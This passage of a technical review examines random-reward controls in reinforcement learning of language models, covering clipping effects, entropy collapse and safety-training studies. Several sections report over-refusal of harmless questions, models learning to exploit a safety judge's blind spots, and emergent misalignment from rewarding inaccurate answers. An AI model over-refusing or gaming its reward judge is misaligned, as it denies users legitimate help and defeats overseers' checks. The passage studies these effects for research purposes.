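In a group of 16 responses with 8 correct, the expected damage is 4 and the standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, these fall to 1.75 and 0.66. So the expected damage from wrong rewards is smaller for a stronger model, and its updates vary less. This fits the observation that training curves were smoother for models that started near 70% accuracy than for those that started near 50%.

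The argument has two gaps as an explanation of gains. First, the formula gives the same damage for 2 correct responses as for 14, so it does not by itself favour strong models over very weak ones. Chen and colleagues add a theorem that separates two kinds of error, rewarding wrong answers and failing to reward right ones. Once most responses are correct, the damage comes increasingly from cases where unrewarded right answers outnumber rewarded wrong ones. The second gap is harder to close. Coin-toss rewards have the same average for correct and wrong responses, so the expected damage equals the whole of the original signal. The argument can therefore explain why strong models suffer less, but not, by itself, why they improve.

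The experiments show such a pattern. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. On the AIME problems, it also improved early in training, as did the larger reasoning model QwQ-32B. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller version of the mathematics model, did not make similar gains. Shao and colleagues also found that this smaller model improved more slowly, gaining nothing from random rewards until after 100 steps. However, the models differ in more than strength. The two reasoning models were trained differently, and Chen and colleagues allowed them responses of up to 8,192 tokens, twice the context window of the Qwen mathematics models.

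### The choice of algorithm

With random rewards, the plain policy gradient is zero in expectation, but PPO and GRPO modify that gradient. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, used random rewards to test how much these modifications matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with two algorithms that use clipping, PPO and GRPO, and two that do not, RLOO and REBEL.

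RLOO compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in its group:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

With a group of $k$ responses, this gives an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. REBEL takes two responses to the same prompt and uses regression to match the change in their relative log-probability to the difference in their rewards.

RLOO and REBEL raised accuracy when the rewards were correct and left it flat when the rewards were random. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards could raise or lower accuracy considerably. Accuracy rose in one GRPO run and fell in another with a different seed. Oertell and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts in PPO and GRPO cause these unexpected changes.

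The opposite results from different seeds are weak evidence of a steady push, since a random walk would also produce them. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. It used a two-armed bandit, a problem with just two actions, both of which had the same average reward. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, showed no preference for either action, while GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start. The problem involves no memorised answers or mathematical ability, so neither can explain this bias.

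Unlike RLOO, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For fair coin tosses in large groups, this nearly doubles the raw updates, which could make a random walk go further, although Adam largely cancels the difference. The division doesn't favour any response on average, because the proof that random advantages average zero includes it. Clipping is therefore the more likely source of the preference in the bandit.

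The three studies largely agree that clipping concentrates probability on likely responses. Shao and colleagues predicted this, Oertell and colleagues observed it in the bandit, and Chen and colleagues measured the corresponding fall in entropy. The studies disagree about what raises accuracy. Chen and colleagues saw gains from GRPO without clipping, while Oertell and colleagues saw none from two other algorithms without clipping.

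Differences in settings may explain part of this conflict. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate a fifth as large, half the batch size, different training problems, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. At a fifth of the learning rate, a random walk covers about a fifth of the distance in the same number of steps. But these settings can't explain why only PPO and GRPO moved if all four algorithms shared them. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. A direct test would be to train GRPO with clipping, GRPO without it, and RLOO from the same checkpoint at the same learning rate, with enough seeds to compare both the average changes and their spread.

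### Two models, the same responses and the same rewards

Differences between models complicate all of these comparisons, because each model normally trains on its own responses. Mao and colleagues instead trained two models on the same responses. They used two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pre-training and one from after 5 billion further tokens of more selective data. They stored each checkpoint's responses to a set of arithmetic word problems and assigned random rewards to them. Both checkpoints then trained on each stored set, with the same rewards and the same initial values for the trainable weights. Each combination of checkpoint and response set had 16 runs of 500 updates.

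| Source of responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Both models saw the same correct and incorrect responses with the same rewards, so Chen and colleagues' damage calculation gives the same result for both and cannot explain the difference. It may help explain why responses from the later checkpoint worked better for both models.

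One run produced most of the difference on the first set. It gained 66.5 points to reach 80.0%, while the other 15 runs of that combination gained about 0.4 points on average. The result on the second set depends less on a single run. Even without its best run, the later checkpoint gained nearly 12 points on average, compared with about 2 for the earlier one.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the later checkpoint had abilities that it did not yet use reliably. They use "reachability" to mean the performance a model can reach through a given kind of training, and argue that current accuracy is a poor guide to it. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints both started at 3.5% on arithmetic, but with correct rewards the best run reached 8.5% from the earlier checkpoint and 55% from the later one. The later checkpoint's additional training data included problems in the style of the arithmetic test, so it had also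 had more training on the task.

The researchers trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints with correct rewards and with random ones, and described three stages. Early in pre-training, neither reward helped much. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, while random ones added 4.3. At the checkpoint described earlier, after the first 5 billion tokens of selective data, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, with most of the gain coming from four of the eight runs.

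The evidence for this third stage is uneven. Across the 12 checkpoints from the period of selective data, the average change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. It exceeded 10 points at only three, after 5, 21 and 42 billion tokens. The well-known gain came from the best of the 12 checkpoints, and its neighbours often gained little or got worse. This pattern looks more like a random walk from a sensitive starting point than a steady push, which should have affected neighbouring checkpoints similarly.

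The order was broadly the same for other tasks and models, with correct rewards starting to work no later than random ones. On code generation, both started to work at about the same time. In SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller model, random rewards remained weak at every checkpoint tested. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions gave a similar order. Full solutions helped earlier checkpoints, while solutions with the numbers masked worked best on later ones. This suggests that the order does not depend on clipping or anything else specific to reinforcement learning.

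Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may be superficial, for example a more reliable way of producing answers. This is plausible because the test limited responses to 96 tokens, so a model that merely learned to reach its answer sooner could have scored higher.

### What the prompts contribute

In the random-token experiment by Mao and colleagues, both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B made large gains only when the prompt kept the mathematics instruction. No response to a meaningless question can be correct, so the gains could not have come from chance rewards for correct answers. The instruction still led the model to write in the style of a worked solution and put its answer in the expected format, and random updates could strengthen those tendencies.

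*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (August 2026) shows how much harm random rewards can do when the prompts are broad. The researchers trained OLMo 3 with random rewards on either 10,000 mixed prompts or 100 mathematics prompts. They tracked the model's entropy and its scores on GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (following instructions).

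Entropy rose on the broad prompts. In a version of the model already fine-tuned on example responses, it rose at around step 400, and performance on all three tests collapsed at around the same time. The model also assigned lower probability to reference text in mathematics, code and instruction following. The paper calls this global unlearning.

On the mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly, and most of the damage stayed within mathematics:

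| Test | Before training | After about 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86% | 32% |
| MMLU | 65% | 62% |
| IFEval | 79% | 77% |

OLMo became more certain and much less accurate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy also stayed low on narrow mathematics prompts, but its accuracy rose. On general chat prompts, its entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high. The paper attributes these results to narrow training sharpening existing habits, which were good in Qwen and bad in OLMo.

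That explanation is hard to reconcile with OLMo's starting score of 86% on GSM8K, which suggests that its habits on school mathematics were good. The result also counts against the idea that strong models benefit from random rewards. However, the training prompts may have been harder than GSM8K, so the model could have been strong on the test and weak on the problems it practised. Any random-reward control should record accuracy on the training prompts before the run, which would show whether this was the case.

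The two conditions also differed in repetition. With 100 prompts instead of 10,000, a run of the same length repeats each prompt 100 times as often. The paper treats this repetition as part of the reason narrow training sharpens habits, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the subject matter. Training on 100 varied prompts, or on 10,000 mathematics prompts, would separate the two effects.

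Earlier fine-tuning delayed the damage from broad prompts. Entropy rose first in the base model, later in the version fine-tuned on example responses, and later still in a version also trained on preferences between pairs of responses. Each stage had made the model more certain, so it probably took more random updates to make its choices uncertain.

### What this suggests for a model trained to refuse

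The experiments above measured mathematics, code and general ability, so the following predictions about safety are inferences. They concern a safety-trained model whose most likely response to a harmful request is a refusal, and which is then trained on random rewards.

If clipping takes effect and the prompts are mostly harmful requests, the model should become more certain of what it already tends to do. It should refuse more often on requests that it usually refuses, so a before-and-after comparison would show a safety gain that the reward did not cause. It should also comply more often with jailbreaks that usually succeed. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time on three quarters of the attacks and 30% of the time on the rest. If training moves these rates to 98% and 10%, the average defence success rate rises only from 75% to 76%, which hides the larger changes in both groups. A control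 should therefore report results for each type of attack.

Without effective clipping, the refusal rate of a model that nearly always refuses has more room to fall than to rise. In the example, steps of equal size lowered the average rate from 88% to 84%. Whether clipping takes effect depends on details such as the number of updates per batch, so two random-reward controls with the same listed clipping threshold could move safety in opposite directions.

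Random updates may also affect refusals more than mathematical solutions, because many refusals begin with the same few phrases. Updates from different harmful prompts would then change the probabilities of the same opening tokens, and a shift in the probability of "Sorry" could change the whole response. The effect might spread to harmless requests with similar wording. Runs with different seeds could produce very different refusal rates, some too high and others too low.

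Training on broad prompts with random rewards could also damage the model's general abilities, and the model may then be unable to give a useful answer to a harmful request. A judge that checks for harmful content would record this as an improvement in safety, while a scorer that matches refusal phrases might record a decline. Tests of general ability would reveal the damage, but it might appear only after several hundred steps in a model with extensive earlier fine-tuning.

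## Random-reward controls in safety and human-feedback studies

Shen and colleagues used random rewards as a control for Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL), their method of rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers. They tested chat models that already refused most harmful requests. SIRL raised the defence success rate of two models by about 14 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by less than one point. On MATH-500, by contrast, random rewards had given Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the improvement it got from rewards for correct answers.

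### A reward for confidence

For each response $o$ to a request $q$, SIRL's training program averages the entropy of the model's choices over the $T$ tokens, and the reward is the negative of this average:

$$r = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

The reward is highest when the model is nearly certain of every next token. This favours safety because models tend to be more certain when they refuse. In 1,000 jailbreak attempts, the average entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is lower when the model is more certain, was 0.477 for safe responses and 1.161 for harmful ones. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the averages were 0.911 and 1.413. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to earlier safety training, which repeatedly trains models on a small set of refusals.

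The entropies of refusals and harmful responses overlap, since their averages differ by only about one standard deviation. If both were normally distributed, a random refusal would have lower entropy than a random harmful response about three quarters of the time. Entropy is therefore a noisy reward for safety, much better than chance but often wrong about a single pair. When all the responses in a group are refusals, the most predictable one gets the highest reward, so training may also make refusals more uniform.

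### Results with random and inverted rewards

Shen and colleagues compared SIRL with three other rewards on two of their four models: an inverted reward that favoured high entropy, a reward that favoured low perplexity (meaning the model assigned high probability to the tokens it chose), and a random reward. The table also gives scores on competition mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval) and general reasoning (BBH).

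| Model | Reward | Defence success | MATH-500 | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 84.3% | 49.0% | 59.1% | 70.9% |
| | Random | 85.2% | 48.6% | 58.5% | 70.1% |
| | Low entropy (SIRL) | 99.1% | 51.2% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| | Low perplexity | 98.7% | 50.8% | 60.3% | 71.6% |
| | High entropy | 72.1% | 45.3% | 54.9% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Before training | 84.7% | 66.3% | 51.8% | 30.4% |
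| | Random | 84.9% | 60.7% | 51.5% | 30.2% |
| | Low entropy (SIRL) | 98.7% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 31.1% |
| | Low perplexity | 97.6% | 65.5% | 53.4% | 30.8% |
| | High entropy | 76.3% | 56.2% | 48.2% | 28.9% |

Llama gained 14.8 points in the SIRL run and 0.9 in the random run, so subtraction attributes 13.9 points to the reward's content. Qwen gained 14.0 and 0.2, which leaves 13.8. The random runs' gains amount to about 18 of the 2,000 attack prompts for Llama and 4 for Qwen. Even if all the prompts were independent, a score near 85% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so both random-run gains could easily be chance.

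The inverted reward supports the same reading. It lowered Llama's defence success rate by 12.2 points and Qwen's by 8.4. If training made models more cautious regardless of the reward, these rates would not have fallen so far.

The results do not show which feature of confident answers made the models safer. In Shen and colleagues' printed examples, the original model writes long, compliant answers to disguised requests, while the SIRL model refuses in a sentence or two. A reward for brevity might therefore also have raised the defence success rate. A run that rewarded answers only for being short could test this, but random rewards cannot, because they remove all the information the reward carries about the answers, not just the information about length.

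Shen and colleagues also address the concern that confidence rewards merely strengthen what a model already knows. They argue that this would be a weakness in mathematics, where researchers want new problem-solving ability, but is the purpose of safety training. This argument is reasonable for a model whose existing refusals are well judged, but if the model already refuses too many harmless requests, the training could make that worse. Shen and colleagues saw signs of this in longer runs, in which mathematics scores rose and then fell as the model began to refuse some harmless questions.

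### How closely the control matched the real run

Shen and colleagues do not report how they drew the random rewards, whether they matched them to the real ones, or how many seeds they ran. But matching is easier here than with a pass-or-fail reward. Average entropies almost never tie, so nearly every group in the SIRL run produced an update, and GRPO scales the advantages in each such group to a mean square of 1. Random draws from any continuous distribution would also almost never tie, and GRPO would scale their advantages in the same way. Fair coin tosses would leave 12.5% of groups of four without an update, which is a small mismatch. The rewards therefore probably drove about as much updating in the random runs as in the SIRL runs.

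The short training time limits what the random runs can show about other methods. All the reported scores come from step 30, which Shen and colleagues chose because SIRL best balanced safety and other abilities at that point. In the idealised walk described earlier, 30 random updates typically end about 5.5 step-lengths from the start, compared with 49 for the 2,400 updates in *Spurious Rewards*. Some effects of random rewards also appear well after step 30. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained nothing until after 100 steps, and OLMo 3 collapsed at around step 400. SIRL's gain is still largely attributable to its reward, since both runs lasted 30 steps, but a method that trains for 300 steps would need its own control.

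More seeds would also help, because a single random-reward run could end near its starting point even if outcomes vary widely across seeds. Both models ended very close to their starting points, which suggests that outcomes vary little, but this is only two runs.

It would have been useful to measure the random runs' defence success rate against each type of attack, and their policy entropy. Shen and colleagues report success rates by attack type for their main methods but only the average for random rewards, so gains against some jailbreaks could have hidden losses against others. Chen and colleagues found that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, and SIRL lowers it deliberately. If entropy also fell in the random runs while safety stayed the same, greater confidence would not be enough to make a model safer, and safety would depend on which responses the model becomes confident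 in.

### The drop in Qwen's mathematics score

Shen and colleagues describe the effect of random rewards as negligible. That is accurate for safety, but Qwen's score on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points, or about 28 problems. This drop may be due to chance. Its standard error is about 3 points if the two scores are independent. Qwen's other two scores fell by no more than 0.3 points, and Llama's mathematics score barely changed.

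If the drop under random rewards is real, it changes how to interpret the other runs. SIRL left Qwen's mathematics score almost unchanged at 66.4%, so a before-and-after comparison suggests it had no effect. But that score is 5.7 points higher than the random run's, which would suggest that the reward's content protected an ability the training procedure would otherwise have damaged. The inverted reward lowered Qwen's score by 10.1 points, only 4.5 more than random rewards did. A few more random runs with different seeds would show which interpretation is right.

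### Rewards and preferences from people

Shen and colleagues also trained their models with RLHF, using an existing reward model for safety. The defence success rate rose by 3.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 8.3 on Qwen2.5-3B. If the random runs are a fair control for RLHF, the content of the human feedback accounts for 2.6 points on Llama and 8.1 on Qwen. The 0.9 points that Llama gained from random rewards are negligible beside SIRL's gain but about a quarter of the gain from RLHF, so controls need to be more precise when the improvement being studied is small.

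The comparison with RLHF is also less secure because the published optimizer settings are for SIRL. The RLHF runs may have used a different learning rate or KL penalty. If so, the comparison would need a separate random-reward run with the RLHF settings.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a different kind of control because it has no rewards to randomise. It trains the model on fixed pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. The model doesn't write new responses during training. DPO raised the defence success rate to 98.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 97.5% on Qwen2.5-3B, almost as high as SIRL did.

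A researcher could instead swap the two labels in each pair at random. Let $m$ measure how much more strongly the trained model favours one response over the other than the reference model does. DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ when the label favours that response and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ when it favours the other, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With labels set by coin toss, the expected loss is

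$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is smallest at $m = 0$, where the model has the same relative preference as the reference, so the expected update is zero at the start of training. Later, the expected update pulls the model back towards its original preferences on these pairs. DPO with random labels therefore limits drift on these pairs, which random rewards don't do without a KL penalty. The program should also draw new labels on every pass through the data. Otherwise, the model can memorise the labels, and the control trains it on a fixed arbitrary rule.

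### Replacing one informative reward with another

Some controls replace the reward with another informative one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used such a control in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* to separate the effect of new prompts from that of new rewards. They wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and rewarded a model for showing these traits. The conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the company's standard mixture made up the rest. They also trained a baseline model on the standard mixture alone, with the same amount of computation.

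The model with trait training did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its scores rose by an average of 9.1 points across all the tests. But its prompts and rewards both differed from the baseline's. The researchers therefore trained a third model on the same conversations and rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. On ten representative tests, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the model with trait training improved significantly on seven.

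This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, because the trait-trained model and the third model trained on the same conversations. It is weaker evidence that the prompts and procedure contribute nothing, because a helpfulness reward also has effects. In *Tulu 3*, training on mathematics and testable instructions coincided with a fall in safety scores. If the new conversations raised an alignment score by 3 points whatever the reward, and the helpfulness reward lowered it by 3, the third model would match the baseline even though the conversations had helped. Assigning random rewards to the same 5% of the data, and keeping the standard rewards for the rest, would measure the effect of the conversations without giving the model another goal.

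Trait training also raised the refusal rate on the alignment tests from 13.2% to 23.9%. To check whether this explained the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only questions that both models had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals therefore don't seem to explain the whole gain, but training itself affects which questions are compared. If the trait-trained model tends to refuse when it would otherwise answer badly, removing those questions raises the average quality of its remaining answers.

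The baseline matters most in a test of whether good behaviour persists. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far the bad behaviour spread. They compared the trait-trained model with one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

| Test (scale 0 to 1) | Fall without earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health advice) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
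| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training may have made good behaviour more durable, but any long run of reinforcement learning might have done the same, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. Putting the standard baseline through the same harmful fine-tuning would show whether the trait data added any durability. A run with random rewards throughout would test more broadly whether reinforcement learning makes existing behaviour harder to change even when the rewards don't depend on what the model does.

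Their experiment with harmful prompts gave the better comparison because it used the baseline with equal computation. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's fell by 0.119. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.052 to 0.212, so ordinary reinforcement learning of the same length is unlikely to explain the trait-trained model's greater resistance to the harmful prompt.

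### Opposite rewards

The harmful fine-tuning test draws on research into emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends this finding to reinforcement learning. It used two prompted language models as graders, one to reward inaccurate answers and the other accurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers in narrow subjects caused significant misalignment in many domains.

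Comparing two opposite rewards gives the total difference between them, but not how much of it comes from the benefit of one and how much from the harm of the other. The SIRL experiments can separate the two because they include a random reward as well as an inverted one. On Llama, defence success ended 27.0 points higher with the low-entropy reward than with the high-entropy reward. The random-reward run ended 13.9 points below the first and 13.1 points above the second, so the two rewards had effects of similar size in opposite directions.

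The same research on emergent misalignment found stronger effects in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training. The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. This is plausible, since a reward can only strengthen responses that the model produces. It also means that a random-reward run from a safety-trained model would be a poor control for a run from a helpful-only model, so each starting model needs its own control.

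### Continued training under the old reward

When researchers add a term to an existing reward, they can keep training another copy of the model under the old reward for the same number of steps. In *CARE-Drive*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this control for a system that plans a car's path over the next four seconds. The old reward scored each path for safety, progress and comfort. In a later stage of training, they added a progress bonus that a path could earn only if it passed all the checks for collisions, staying on the road, safe distance and comfort.

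All the runs in this comparison started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, optimizer settings and number of updates. The program also matched the size of the advantages. With $v$ for the advantages under the ordinary reward and $u$ for those under the reward in use, it computed

$$A = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(v)}{\mathrm{RMS}(u)}$$

where RMS is the root mean square over the batch. A larger bonus could therefore change which paths the update favoured, but not the overall strength of the update.

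After five more passes through the data, the system with the bonus scored 88.840 out of 100, 0.102 points more than the 88.738 scored with the old reward. Half the bonus gave 88.749, and double the bonus gave 88.720, slightly worse than no bonus. Ma and colleagues give no interval for these differences, but in a comparison of two other versions on the same 12,146 driving scenes, the 95% interval ran from −0.336 to 0.410. A gain of 0.1 could easily be noise, particularly as it was the best result from three bonus sizes on the test scenes.

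Ma and colleagues also tried a penalty for collisions and leaving the road, again with a control trained on the old reward. The average cost of these failures was 0.0567 in the control, 0.0575 with the penalty in the position stage, and 0.0585 with the penalty in the heading stage. In the heading run, the number of scenes with an imperfect collision score fell from 204 to 201, but the number in which the car left the road rose from 497 to 522. Without the control, a small improvement over an earlier checkpoint could have been mistaken for a benefit of the penalty. The control used the same seed as an earlier run and reproduced its score, which confirms that the training was repeatable but does not show how much results vary between seeds.

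A control trained with the old reward isolates only the effect of the added term. Some of the driving system's earlier improvement might have come from the training procedure, and the comparison would not show this because both runs would share it.

### Six safety rewards and no random one

Comparing several informative rewards also doesn't show how much training would change a model without one. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using a commercial safety judge called Jev. The judge returns the probability that a response is harmful, and the main reward on harmful prompts was 1 minus that probability. Other versions rounded the probability to 0 or 1, used a different judge for some or all responses, or added a score for helpfulness on harmless prompts. The only comparison without a safety reward was with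 the untrained models.

On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, attacks on the untrained Llama model succeeded 28.7% of the time. After 300 training steps, the rate was between 1.7% and 16.7%, depending on the reward and the seed. On Qwen, it fell from 24.0% to between 2.7% and 23.7%. All 20 runs with the main optimizer settings ended below their starting point, one by only 0.3 points.

Random drift is unlikely to explain this pattern, since it would probably have made some of the models less safe. Clipping is also unlikely to have pushed the models steadily in one direction, because the program made only one update on each batch. The content of the rewards therefore probably caused most of the improvement, though no control measured how much.

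The size of the improvement in any one run is much less certain. With the main reward, Llama's final attack rate was 4.0% with one seed and 15.3% with the other. In a run that used binary verdicts from a different judge, it was 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. Lee and colleagues do not determine what causes such collapses. Random-reward runs with the same settings could show whether the optimizer alone produces swings of this size.

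These experiments also show why such a control would need careful matching. With the rounded reward, 92% of Llama's groups of eight responses to harmful prompts had identical rewards and so gave no reward-driven update. Rewards assigned by a fair coin would have produced updates from about 12 times as many groups. Even the main reward, which could take any value from 0 to 1, left 70–75% of Llama's groups tied, compared with 40% of Qwen's. Random draws between 0 and 1 would almost never tie, so a continuous random reward won't necessarily match a continuous real one. Permuting the judge's scores within each group would match it, because the same groups would stay tied.

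A control would be especially useful for explaining side effects. Under the main reward, Llama's answers to ordinary instructions won only 22.7% and 34.1% of comparisons with the untrained model's answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. The safety reward may have made the model less helpful. Or the cause may be that, on harmless prompts, the program rewarded the model only for not refusing. When all eight answers complied, tiny differences in the judge's probability of a refusal could have set the advantages, as the added noise does in reward dithering. Training on such differences might have damaged the answers much as training on an arbitrary rule would. Adding the helpfulness score raised the win rates to 59.4% and 53.2%, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the score gave the model new information about good answers.

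Lee and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They counted responses that a second judge rated harmful but Jev rated safe with high confidence. With the main reward, these fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in one Llama run and from 1.74% to 1.30% in the other. With the rounded reward, they rose from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. They conclude that rounding the reward shifted harmful responses toward ones that Jev fails to detect.

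Random rewards can directly test that conclusion. A model that never receives the judge's scores cannot learn to exploit them, so repeating the count in a random-reward run would show how much of the rise comes from general drift in the responses. Errors by the second judge would still affect the count, and they are a serious problem here. In an audit of other runs, people reviewed responses that Jev had passed but the second judge had flagged, and judged only 13.3% of them harmful.

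### Safety after training on mathematics and code

In the final case, the reward is unrelated to safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon tested whether rewarding a model for correct mathematics or code weakens its refusals. They compared models before and after such training on five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 points (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1). In models that other teams had fine-tuned on worked solutions, the rate rose by 24.8 points.

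Results differ greatly between models, which the average does not show. The next table gives the rate of harmful responses on the largest of the five sets, which has 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Reward and algorithm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
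| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |

The least safe model improved and all the others got slightly or moderately worse. The rise of 5.8 points in the 32-billion-parameter model is almost four times its standard error. Random updates could push results in these directions, because noise tends to lower a high refusal rate, as in the earlier example of a model that refuses 88% of the time, and raise a low one. The fall of 24.6 points in the first row looks too large for noise alone, and learning mathematics may have changed how the model responds to any request. Random-reward runs from the same starting models would help separate the two effects.

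Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect little change. They treat each response as following one of a set of possible paths. For a given prompt, let $g$ be the probability that a path leads to a correct answer and $s$ the probability that it leads to a safe one. They prove that the policy $\pi^\star$ that best balances reward against the KL penalty changes the average safety of the reference policy by

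$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}, \qquad w = e^{g/\beta}$$

If correctness and safety are independent across paths, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

For a coin-toss reward, $g$ is the same for every path, so $w$ is constant and the covariance is zero. The theory therefore predicts that random rewards leave safety unchanged for any model or prompt, which makes a random-reward run a good test of whether the theory describes real training. The formula compares a starting policy with an ideal end point that a real run may never reach. It also treats each prompt separately, while in a real model an update on a mathematics problem changes parameters that the model also uses to respond to harmful requests. A clear change in safety under random rewards would have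 to come from such omitted effects.

The same run would test the paper's main practical conclusion, that safety was preserved because the rewards were verifiable. Cho and colleagues conclude this mainly because the models fine-tuned on worked solutions became less safe. But those models learned from solutions written by other models or people, while the models trained with reinforcement learning learned from their own responses. If random rewards preserved safety equally well, verifiability could not be the reason, and training on a model's own responses would be a more likely explanation.

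## What each pattern of results allows one to conclude

The conclusions we can draw from a random-reward run depend on how its scores compare with those of the starting model and the real run, and on how much they vary between seeds. The table covers five possible outcomes. It assumes that the real reward raised the safety score and that the control differs from the real run only in the reward's content.

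| Control's result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (close to the starting score) | The gain depended on the reward's content | Which part of the content mattered, and whether the model learned safe behaviour or the scorer's mistakes |
| Equal to the real run | This gain on this test did not require the content | Whether both runs changed the model in the same way, and whether the test could have shown a difference |
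| Partway | The content achieved more than noise did | How much of the real run's gain came from the procedure, and whether closer matching would change the gap |
| Split by seed | Chance alone can produce a large gain from this starting point | The average effect, unless there are many seeds |
| Worse than the start | The content at least prevented some damage | Whether the reward taught anything new, and whether gentler settings would have avoided the damage |

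When the random-reward control ends below the starting model, it can show that a reward was useful even if it didn't raise the score. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, training OLMo 3 with random rewards on mathematics prompts lowered its score on school mathematics from 86% to 32%. If a real reward had kept the score at 86%, a before-and-after comparison would have shown no effect, even though the model would have finished 54 points above the control.

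*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) reports a case from safety training in which a random control achieved part of a defence's benefit. The models learn from their own verdicts on their answers, and the researchers defend them against an attack called Re-Ranking. The defence projects the training updates using directions computed from the verdict scores, while the control uses random directions and matches the size of the updates. After three rounds of training, the defended model scored 10.7 and 7.8 points higher than an undefended one on the study's two measures. The random control achieved 5.4 and 5.8 points of that advantage, or about half and three quarters. On the first measure, every version finished below its starting score, so the defence only reduced a loss.

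### An invented example

In this invented example, a model's defence success rate is 84% before training. Five runs with random rewards average 90%, with a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds. Five runs with the real reward average 96%, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

In percentage points, the control made half of the real run's gain (6 of 12 points). The share is smaller in log-odds, where a rate $p$ becomes $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

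$$\frac{2.197-1.658}{3.178-1.658} \approx 0.35$$

The scales differ in how much weight they give to the last few successful attacks. The share of attacks that succeed is 16% before training, 10% under the control and 4% under the real reward. Both drops are 6 percentage points, but the first removes 37.5% of the successful attacks and the second removes 60% of those that remain. Percentage points work for estimating how many attacks will get through, while log-odds are often better for comparing models that start at different rates. Anyone who claims that half the gain came from training should therefore say which scale they used.

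The 6-point difference between the two averages is also uncertain. Welch's method, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gives its standard error and degrees of freedom:

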